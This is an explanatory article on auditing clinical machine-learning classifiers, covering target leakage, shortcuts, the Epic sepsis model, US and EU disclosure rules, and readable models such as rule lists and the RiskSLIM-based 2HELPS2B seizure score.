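# Explainability of machine-learning classifiers in clinical diagnosis

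## What diagnostic classifiers are and what an audit asks of them

A diagnostic classifier is a program that learns from past cases to assign a patient to a class, such as ill or not ill, usually with a probability. Researchers have built classifiers that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or whether a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram has a rhythm disorder. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how the program gets from a patient's data to its answer. It matters because a classifier can give right answers by relying on patterns unrelated to the disease, and those patterns may not hold at another hospital.

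Diagnostic classifiers estimate what condition a patient has now, while prognostic models estimate what will happen later, such as death or a complication of surgery. Developers build both with the same methods, and several of the best-documented audits concern models that predict death.

### From past cases to a decision

One example is ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* (Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues, 2023) describes its data, which came from 5,909 patients recruited at 24 centres between 1999 and 2012. The model receives nine items of information about each patient, called inputs or, in many papers, features. They are age, the blood level of a protein called CA125, the type of hospital, and six ultrasound findings, such as the diameter of the mass. Each patient also has a label, which is the answer the classifier should learn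 to give. The labels came from pathologists, who examined the tissue after surgery.

Training sets the numbers inside the model. The training program starts with provisional numbers, computes a probability for every patient, compares it with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until further adjustment makes little difference. A common measure of mismatch is the negative log-likelihood, which for one patient is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If a tumour is malignant, the mismatch is 0.11 when the model gave malignancy a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gave 10%. Any input that reduces the mismatch can come to influence the predictions, because the calculation contains no information about why an input goes with the label.

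Developers then test the model on patients whose data were not used in training. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the training cases, while external validation uses patients from another hospital, period or setting.

The output is only a probability, so a surgeon needs a threshold to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual ADNEX threshold of 10% means clinicians accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per needed one) to 40% (three for every two). The threshold is therefore a medical judgement about harms and cannot be learned through training.

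Van Calster and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 894 women whom hospitals recruited after ADNEX was complete:

| Predicted probability of malignancy | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. With a higher threshold, the classifier would generally miss more cancers but spare more women an unnecessary operation.

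The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours make 199,640 possible pairs, and ADNEX ranked about 91% of them correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.91. The AUC reflects only the ranking of the probabilities, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every woman would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

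Many models add up effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 10% gives ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20, and a probability of 50% gives 0. If an ultrasound finding adds 1 to the log-odds, a woman whose probability was 10% moves to 23%, while one at 50% moves to 73%. The same weight in a model can therefore change the probability by different amounts, depending on where the patient started.

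### The main kinds of model

Rules state conditions that a person can check one by one. *Diagnostic Performances of Ultrasound-Based Models for Predicting Malignancy* describes the IOTA Simple Rules for ovarian masses, which list five benign and five malignant ultrasound features. A mass counts as malignant if it has a malignant feature and no benign one, and as benign if it has a benign feature and no malignant one. A point score works similarly, but it gives each finding a number of points and uses the total to estimate the risk.

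In an additive model, the log-odds are a sum of separate curves, one for each input, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs. A reader can see from the curve for age alone how much each age adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. Logistic regression is the simplest case, in which every curve is a straight line.

A support vector machine represents each patient as a point in a space with one dimension per input and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If a flat boundary doesn't separate the classes well, a similarity formula (a kernel) allows a curved one. The prediction then depends on how closely a new patient resembles certain training patients, called support vectors, and the model no longer has one weight per input that a person can read.

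A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Image networks can have millions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise.

Ledger and colleagues used six training methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a support vector machine, to build models from the same nine ADNEX inputs, and tested them on 3,199 later patients. The AUCs for telling benign from malignant tumours all lay between 0.89 and 0.92, but for 29% of the patients the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a benign tumour were at least 20 percentage points apart. Some of that spread probably comes from the support vector machine, whose probabilities matched the observed frequencies worst. Even so, two models with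 the same inputs and nearly the same AUC can give the same woman quite different probabilities, so an audit of one model does not cover the other.

### Readable inputs and readable functions

The word "explainable" covers two different properties, and a model can have either without the other. One is whether the inputs have a meaning outside the model, as blood pressure does but the brightness of one pixel in a scan does not. The other is whether a person can follow how the model combines its inputs, which is easy for a sum of six terms but not for a calculation with a million weights.

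| Inputs | Function | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable | Followable | The IOTA Simple Rules, applied to ultrasound findings |
| Nameable | Not followable | A neural network that receives the nine ADNEX inputs |
| Not nameable | Followable | A short weighted sum of texture statistics that software computes from a mammogram |
| Not nameable | Not followable | A deep network that detects atrial fibrillation from the raw voltages of a heart trace |

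For an audit, a readable model is one that belongs in the top row, where an auditor can follow the named inputs and their effects directly in the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a similar requirement called decomposability, under which every input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton also describes a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.

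A model's type does not determine which row it belongs in. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Inputs also vary in how easy they are to interpret. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with six clinicians on models that predicted complications after cardiac surgery, which is a prognostic task. Some inputs were summaries that software had calculated from a series of measurements, and these were harder to interpret than the original signals. In a separate project on child-welfare screening, the model was a linear regression with inputs in ordinary English, but most of the users' confusion still came from the inputs, one of which was "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

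A model is a black box when nobody can tell from reading it how it uses its inputs. The usual reason is that the model is complex, but Ordish and Hall (2020) note in *Black box medicine and transparency* that even a simple formula is a black box to everyone outside the company that keeps it secret. They add that a model one person can interpret may be unintelligible to another with less technical training.

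### The questions for an auditor

An audit is a systematic check of what a classifier relies on and where it goes wrong. Clinicians' own requests point towards it. One intensive-care clinician, whom *Before the Clinic* (2025) quotes, "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Weights are a good start where they exist, but they do not answer everything on the auditor's list:

1. Which inputs matter? A model may receive forty inputs and depend on three. An input matters to the extent that changing it, or withholding it, changes the predictions.

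2. In which direction does each input move the prediction? The auditor compares the answer with medical knowledge, though a surprising direction is not proof of a fault. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also contains indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight has a meaning only alongside the other inputs.

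3. For which patients does this hold? An input can be harmless on average and decisive for a small group. Ordish and Hall accordingly distinguish global interpretability, which concerns the model's general behaviour, from local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for a single prediction. An audit needs both.

4. Would each input still be valid at another hospital? One ADNEX input records whether the patient attended a specialist oncology centre. That is a fact about the hospital and not about the tumour. It can still be informative, since specialist centres tend to receive more suspicious cases, but its meaning depends on local referral habits. The developers did consider stability between centres when they chose the inputs; many developers do not.

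The fourth question is the hardest to answer from the model alone, because it requires knowing how hospitals produce their records. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, observe that two institutions may file equivalent laboratory tests under different codes, and that a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of a test being ordered at a weekend.

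### Why a high test score is not enough

Three faults account for much of what auditors look for.

- Target leakage is the use of an input that would not be known at the moment of use or that already contains the answer, such as a prescription for sepsis treatment in a model meant to detect sepsis.
- Treatment confounding is a misleading pattern that arises because doctors treated some patients differently before the outcome was on record, as when asthma appeared to lower the risk of death from pneumonia.
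- A shortcut is a signal that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but is no sign of the disease, such as a surgeon's ink beside a mole or a marker on an X-ray.

All of these can raise a test score and need not lower it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on the predictions and the correct labels, not on how the model arrived at the predictions.

Suppose a skin clinic's surgeons draw ink marks beside 90% of the moles that turn out to be malignant and 10% of those that turn out to be benign. A classifier that detects only the ink would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the clinic's photographs for testing, those photographs would contain ink in about the same proportions, so the classifier would score about as well on them. At a clinic that photographs moles without ink marks, the classifier would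 give every patient the same answer and its AUC would be 0.5.

The same thing happens with real data. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict death in hospital, rather than a diagnosis, from billing codes that staff finalise only after discharge. They split training and test admissions by date and let no patient appear in both, which is more careful than a random split. The AUCs were still between 0.971 and 0.976, and brain death and palliative care were among the most influential codes. The codes for the test admissions were also finalised after discharge, so the careful split could not expose the problem.

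External validation is a stronger test, but it reveals a fault only when the new hospital's data don't share it. It would expose a model's reliance on ink marks at a clinic with different habits, but not its reliance on codes assigned after discharge at a hospital that keeps its records the same way. A lower score also doesn't identify the cause, because performance changes when a disease is more common at the new site or when its doctors define the disease differently. Lasko and colleagues describe a pattern that many developers will recognise, in which a model does poorly at a second hospital, recovers once that hospital's data are added to the training set, and can then drop back to nearly random performance at a third.

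They also argue that not every such signal is cheating. They see no reason to deny a model context that a radiologist would want, such as who ordered the film and why, if it improves the prediction. That seems right up to a point, but a radiologist who moves to a hospital where films are ordered for other reasons will notice the difference. A trained classifier with fixed weights won't adjust to the change, so somebody has to find out beforehand which of its inputs depend on local practice.

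## Getting the list of inputs and finding those that give the answer away

An audit can begin before anyone looks inside the model. The auditor asks the developer for a list of every input and records where each one comes from. This list can expose target leakage without further analysis. The same check works for a point score or a deep network because it concerns the hospital's records.

### What to record about each input

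The auditor first needs to know when each input becomes available. Suppose a nurse takes blood for a culture on Monday and the laboratory reports bacteria on Wednesday. Some databases file the result under the time of the sample, so a developer who selects everything dated Monday also gives the classifier the result from Wednesday. Staff may also revise an entry later, as with the billing codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied.

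Who or what records each input also matters. A monitor logs a heart rate, a nurse types in a pain score, and coding staff assign a diagnosis code from the finished record. The nurse and coding staff can tell the auditor what an entry means in practice and whether a new form or billing rule has changed that meaning.

Some inputs exist only because a clinician suspected something. For example, doctors tend to measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, in patients who worry them. A classifier can therefore learn from the fact that the test was ordered, even when the result is normal.

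Missing values need an entry too, because most programs require a value in every cell. A developer might fill a gap with the average, a normal value or zero, which caused problems in the pneumonia data discussed later. A separate category for "not measured" is more accurate, but it also lets the classifier use the fact that nobody saw a reason to measure.

Finally, a clinician writes down the direction of effect they would expect medically for each input. The answer can be "up", "down", "no expectation" or a shape. For example, both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of sepsis, so the expected curve for temperature is a U.

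The clinician should write down which way each input is expected to move the prediction before seeing any results, since people easily explain a pattern they have already seen. Suppose a model's predicted risk of sepsis falls as heart rate rises. A clinician who sees that curve first may reason that nurses notice a racing heart and call for help early, yet the same clinician would have accepted the opposite curve without comment. If the clinician has already written that risk should rise with heart rate, the mismatch is obvious and somebody has to look into it. The list of suspect inputs should also be written before anyone sees the results, because an auditor who knows how much accuracy an input contributes will be tempted to find reasons to keep it.

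### A worked example for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Imagine a classifier that recalculates each ward patient's probability of sepsis every hour, so that it can alert staff before they have recognised the condition. Part of its inventory might look like this:

| Input | When known | Who records it | Depends on suspicion? | If missing | Expected effect on risk | Decision |
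|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | At admission | Admissions clerk | No | Rarely missing | Up with age | Keep |
| Temperature | At once | Nurse | Partly, as worrying patients get more readings | Last reading stands | Up at both extremes | Keep |
| Lactate | When the laboratory reports | Laboratory | Yes | "Not measured" | Up with the value | Test with and without |
| Antibiotic order | When the doctor places it | Doctor | Yes | "No order" | Up | Remove |
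| Billing code for sepsis | After discharge | Coding staff | Yes | "No code" | Up | Remove |

Timing alone rules out the billing code. The antibiotic order is harder to catch because it is in the record at the hour of the prediction and its effect has the expected direction. Only the column on suspicion reveals the problem, which is that a doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis has already done what the alert was supposed to prompt.

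The order may even be part of the label. Researchers who identify sepsis in old records commonly treat antibiotics together with a culture as evidence that doctors suspected an infection, so a classifier that receives the order receives part of the label's definition.

Whether an input is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. The antibiotic order is a good input for counting a hospital's sepsis cases from last year, but not for an early warning. Removing it alone may not be enough, because orders for fluids, cultures and repeat lactate tests carry much of the same information. The auditor can remove all these inputs together and retrain the model, or leave the model unchanged and score it only on the hours before the first of these orders.

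### Removing suspect inputs in steps

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used the first of these methods. Their data came from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone survey. Published papers repeatedly report an AUC of about 0.89 for heart disease models based on this survey. The task was to identify which of 442,067 respondents in 2022 reported ever having had a heart attack, and 25,108 did. This is closer to diagnosis than to prognosis, but the survey could not include anyone whose heart attack was fatal, and it missed heart attacks that no doctor had diagnosed.

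Before fitting any model, the researchers sorted 39 inputs into tiers by their risk of leakage. The full set included two inputs that they regarded as consequences of the diagnosis: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. The main screening tier excluded both. Another tier also excluded a previous stroke, and the strictest included only 15 items that people can report without a clinician, such as age, smoking and body mass index.

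They trained ten models on each tier. Among them were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves are built from such trees. Two were tabular foundation models, neural networks that their developers have trained in advance on many tables and that make predictions for a new table without further training. These are the AUCs for five of the ten:

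| Model | All 39 inputs | 37 inputs, without angina and CT scan | 36 inputs, also without stroke | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8326 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8354 | 0.8225 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8362 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8352 | 0.8218 |
| Tabular foundation model (TabICL) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8359 | 0.8222 |

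Removing the two suspect inputs lowered every model's AUC by between 0.049 and 0.051. The share of pairs that the explainable boosting machine ranked wrongly rose from 10.7% to 15.7%, an increase of nearly half. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the people flagged really are cases, fell further, from 0.42 to 0.26. Removing the next 22 inputs, including the stroke question, lowered AUC by only about 0.02 in total.

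The loss was almost the same for all ten models, so the extra accuracy came from the inputs and not from any model's sophistication. The researchers write that a model given a respondent's angina diagnosis "is transcribing a record back to itself". That is probably too strong, because angina often precedes a first heart attack and the survey does not record which came first. For some respondents, the angina diagnosis would have been a legitimate warning sign. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that other boundaries between tiers are defensible, and note that the 37 inputs still contain some traces of medical care, such as the time since the last check-up.

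They then used an equivalence test to check whether the readable model was as accurate as the others. They set a margin in advance, 0.005 of AUC, and counted two models as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between their AUCs lay between −0.005 and +0.005. An ordinary significance test can't show that two models are equally accurate, because it may fail to detect a difference for lack of data.

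With all 39 inputs, the explainable boosting machine was equivalent to each of the other nine models. With 37 inputs, it was equivalent to eight of them, including the boosted trees, the neural network and TabICL, but the foundation model TabPFN trailed it by 0.0042 (interval 0.0031 to 0.0053). The researchers attribute this gap to TabPFN having received eight samples of 10,000 respondents, while TabICL received all 265,240 training cases.

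For this survey, a readable model performed almost as well as the best model. Plain logistic regression also came within 0.004 of the best model on the 37 inputs, which suggests that the answers contain few complicated patterns for a flexible model to find. The result is weaker evidence about laboratory series or images, which may contain more of them.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, using the 34 inputs available in both years. No model's performance fell by more than 0.0016. The models were stable, but a second survey with the same questions could not have revealed the leakage.

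### When the input is a clinical note

Inputs are harder to list when they are free text, since one note can contain hundreds of separate facts. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Discharge is an operational outcome, not a diagnosis, but the leak would look much the same in a diagnostic model that reads notes. Of 1,956 admissions, 438 ended the day after surgery.

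The researchers filtered the notes by date so that the model would receive only what staff wrote before the decision to discharge. Phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (the first day after the operation) remained, because surgeons write down their plans in advance. To find which words mattered, the team used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. "Discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about imminent release consistently ranked near the top.

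They then masked every word in the training notes that had a high SHAP value and was also on a prepared list of discharge terms, and trained the same model again. They left the test notes unmasked.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of positive predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities; lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

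The model became more cautious and its probabilities more accurate. Cho and colleagues did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the change may come from masking any words at all.

The date filter was also flawed. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept notes from the day of surgery, even though that was the day before discharge. For everyone else, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A note containing "home tomorrow", written the day before discharge, could therefore remain for the first group but not for the second. No hospital could apply this filter, because it requires knowing the discharge date in advance. Cutting off every patient's notes at the same hour after surgery would have avoided the problem.

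In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the same group combined the notes with structured records such as laboratory values. Before masking, one boosted-tree model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges, with 17 false alarms. After masking, three tree-based models no longer predicted any discharges at the 50% threshold, although their AUCs stayed around 0.9. The researchers interpret this as a tradeoff of strict masking. However, the figures after masking imply that about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% before, so something other than the masking seems to have changed.

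Some of these phrases express sound clinical judgement. A surgeon who writes "home tomorrow if pain controlled" has examined the patient, and the note is available at the time of prediction. But as with the antibiotic order, a model that repeats the surgeon's plan gives the surgeon no new information, though it could help a bed manager who has no time to read every note.

Structured records can also give the answer away. Models that used only those records reached AUCs of up to 0.95, mainly through procedure codes and demographic data, and Cho and colleagues considered this clinically plausible. An auditor would still ask whether the codes described the operation as booked or billing staff added them afterwards.

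### The Epic sepsis model

The antibiotic order in the worked example has a real precedent in a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes record software for hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. It was a form of logistic regression, but the company kept the formula secret.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Later that year, the news site STAT reported that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders.

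*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) then measured how well the model did before clinicians had acted. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the same university, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.62 when every score up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis was counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after the study excluded scores that came after a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

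Any model would show part of that fall. Doctors recognise the obvious cases quickly, so the hours before treatment contain a larger share of difficult ones. But those are the hours in which an alert could change what happens to the patient, and the model provided no useful ranking during them.

Epic has since released a second version. STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it does not remove leakage by itself, because each hospital's records still contain its doctors' orders. Auditors still need to score the new version on the period before treatment.

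### What an auditor can demand by law

A hospital can repeat Kamran's test using only the model's scores and the times of its own orders. Getting a full list of the model's inputs requires the developer's cooperation, and the main rules in the United States and the European Union give outside auditors no general right to that list.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a law of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on which programs qualify. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

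1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a device that takes measurements from the body.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

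Image classifiers fail the first condition, however good their explanations are. The condition depends on the type of input, according to the full text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the scan itself is an image, and even software that only measures a nodule on it is a device. Similarly, exempt software can take a doctor's note of atrial fibrillation as input, but not the heart trace that shows it.

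The condition on independent review comes closest to a right to the list of inputs. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs, with a plain-language explanation of how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need. It also recommends a description of the development data and the validation results, and a warning when a patient's values are missing or unexpected. These recommendations cover several columns of the sepsis table but not the one on clinical suspicion. Developers need not publish any weights, since a summary of the general approach can be enough. The recommendations are also only advice, so developers may make independent review possible in another way.

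Sepsis alerts fall outside the exemption too. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry rely too readily on an automated suggestion and have no time to review its basis. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program would be a device if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The guidance does not cover what device makers must disclose, so it helps an auditor least with sepsis alerts and image classifiers.

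A second US rule dealt directly with disclosure. It covered hospital record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes", such as the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and performance.

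Even this list was shorter than an auditor would want. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the regulation required developers to disclose whether a tool used race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health-status assessments as inputs. They did not have to disclose whether it used an antibiotic order. If no information on external validation was available, the software only had to indicate that. Only a limited set of users at the hospital could access the information, and developers had to supply it only for tools they themselves provided as part of the certified software.

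The requirement is about to end. In October 2026, ONC completed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that eliminates these "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC had also planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from three amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, the source attributes remain a legal requirement.

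The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. The Act does not require a readable model, and the instructions go to the hospital, not the public.

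These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU law already regulates, including medical devices and therefore most diagnostic classifiers. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients.

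Until then, a hospital's best opportunity to get this information is when it negotiates the purchase contract. The hospital can make it a condition of sale that the developer disclose the full list of inputs, when each becomes available, and how missing values are coded. It can also ask for accuracy figures for predictions made before treatment began.

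## Reading rules, point scores and evolved formulas

Once auditors have the list of inputs, they need to know what the model does with them. If the model is a short set of rules, a point score or a compact formula, they can find this out by reading it. Readers can still misunderstand each of these forms, often because of how a program learned it.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. The usual training program starts with all the patients, tries every input and cut-off, and keeps the test that best separates the ill from the well. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups until the groups are too small or too uniform to split. Every patient follows one path to a final group, or leaf, and the prediction is the share of training patients in that leaf who were ill.

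This search is greedy because it picks the best test at each step without checking whether a worse first test would have led to a better tree. Replacing a few patients in the training data can change the first test and then everything below it.

A rule list is a tree with a single trunk: if the first condition holds, stop; otherwise go on to the next. Suppose a program learned this list from 1,000 emergency patients with a cough:

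| Order | Rule | Patients caught | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If oxygen saturation is below 90% | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| 2 | Otherwise, if temperature is 38.5 °C or more | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| 3 | Otherwise, if age is 75 or over | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 4 | Otherwise | 500 | 25 (5%) |

The 10% risk in the third rule applies only to older patients with adequate oxygen and no high fever, because the first two rules already cover the rest. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients are 75 or over, and that 120 of them fall under the first rule and 80 under the second. If the rates in the table hold at every age, 72 + 32 + 10 = 114 of the 300 have pneumonia, or 38%. If the age rule had come first, its percentage would have been 38%, and the other rules' percentages would have changed too.

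An auditor therefore writes out each rule in full, including the fact that all the earlier conditions were false, as in "saturation 90% or more, temperature below 38.5 °C, and age 75 or over". This also makes it easier to see what happens to missing values. If nobody recorded the oxygen saturation, many programs treat the first condition as false, and the patient moves down the list towards lower risks. A breathless patient without a reading could then appear safer than one with a reading of 89%.

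### Point scores

In a point score, the order of the findings doesn't matter, because each adds its points whatever the others are. Developers have traditionally made such scores by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced a method called RiskSLIM that searches for the best whole-number score directly. It minimises

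(1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs that receive points)

Here n is the number of patients, sᵢ is the total for patient i, including a constant that is the same for everyone, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient has the condition and −1 if not. The predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so the total is the log-odds. The first part of the formula is the average mismatch (the negative log-likelihood). The second part adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for each input, so the score includes an input only if it reduces the mismatch by more than C₀. The points must also be small whole numbers, for example between −5 and 5.

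The search is difficult because the weights must be whole numbers, so the program cannot adjust them gradually towards their best values. RiskSLIM divides the possible scores into groups and calculates a limit on how good the best score in each group could be. It discards a group if that limit is worse than a score it has already found. If it can discard every other score, it has proved that the remaining one is the best for these data and restrictions. A poor result then suggests a problem with the restrictions or the data rather than with the search.

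Rounding harms the predicted risks more than the ranking of patients. Ustun and Rudin compared methods on a set of 961 mammograms, limiting each model to five inputs. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5.0 percentage points for RiskSLIM, 10.5 for simple rounding, and 16.2 when the weights were scaled to fill the permitted range before rounding. The AUCs were all between 0.83 and 0.85.

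The mammogram score gives a mass one point for an irregular shape and one if the woman is 60 or over. It subtracts one point for an oval shape, one for an obscured margin and two for a sharply defined margin. These directions look reasonable, but a total of 0, which a woman under 60 gets if her mass has none of these features, corresponds to a 50% risk of cancer. That figure reflects the dataset, in which 46% of the cases were cancers. In a screening programme, where far fewer women have cancer, the points might still rank patients usefully but the risk table would be badly wrong, so an auditor has to check both.

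#### One patient's seizure risk

The best-known RiskSLIM score in medicine is 2HELPS2B, which estimates whether a critically ill patient will have a seizure during monitoring of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). It predicts an event and does not diagnose a disease. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built it from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals and allowed at most six inputs. Consider a patient with a brain haemorrhage whose EEG shows discharges on one side that repeat 2.5 times a second, as well as some isolated spikes:

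| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 1 |
| "Plus" features (superimposed rhythmic, sharp or fast activity) | 1 | 0 |
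| Total | | 3 |

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, later checked the score on 2,111 other patients. The table compares the predicted risks with the share of patients who had a seizure in each study:

| Total | Predicted | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
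| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 or more | Above 95% | 92% | |

The patient's predicted risk is 50%. The published risks fit a formula in which the log-odds equal the total score minus 3, so the auditor can work out the effect of any change. If the family reports an earlier seizure, the risk rises to 73%. If a second reader measures the repeating discharges at exactly 2 per second, the risk falls to 27%. The predicted risk therefore depends heavily on how consistently readers measure that frequency.

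The score also slightly underestimates risk at a total of 2, predicting 27% when the observed risk was 34% in both studies. A reader can explain this error, because every point must add the same amount to the log-odds, so the prediction for one total cannot be changed without changing the others.

Some information was lost before training. Struck and colleagues combined patterns they considered similar in risk, and three of these now share a point. Yet 44% of the recordings with periodic discharges on one side included a seizure, compared with 28% for each of the other two patterns. In the 2020 study, the researchers also counted any finding missing from the records as absent in the patient. A zero can therefore mean either that a reader looked for the finding and did not see it or that nobody recorded it.

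Each new use of the 2HELPS2B score needs checking against the score's purpose. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates the score to recovery and death in hospital, but its seizure percentages don't apply to those outcomes.

#### Restrictions and labels

RiskSLIM lets clinicians restrict the model using medical knowledge. For seizures, they required that an earlier seizure never lower the predicted risk. Such a rule makes a score easier to accept, but it can hide problems in the data. If treatment confounding makes a dangerous condition look protective, an unrestricted model gives it a negative weight, which someone may question. The restricted model is likely to give it zero points, which removes it from the score and may leave the problem unnoticed. Auditors should ask to see the unrestricted fit too.

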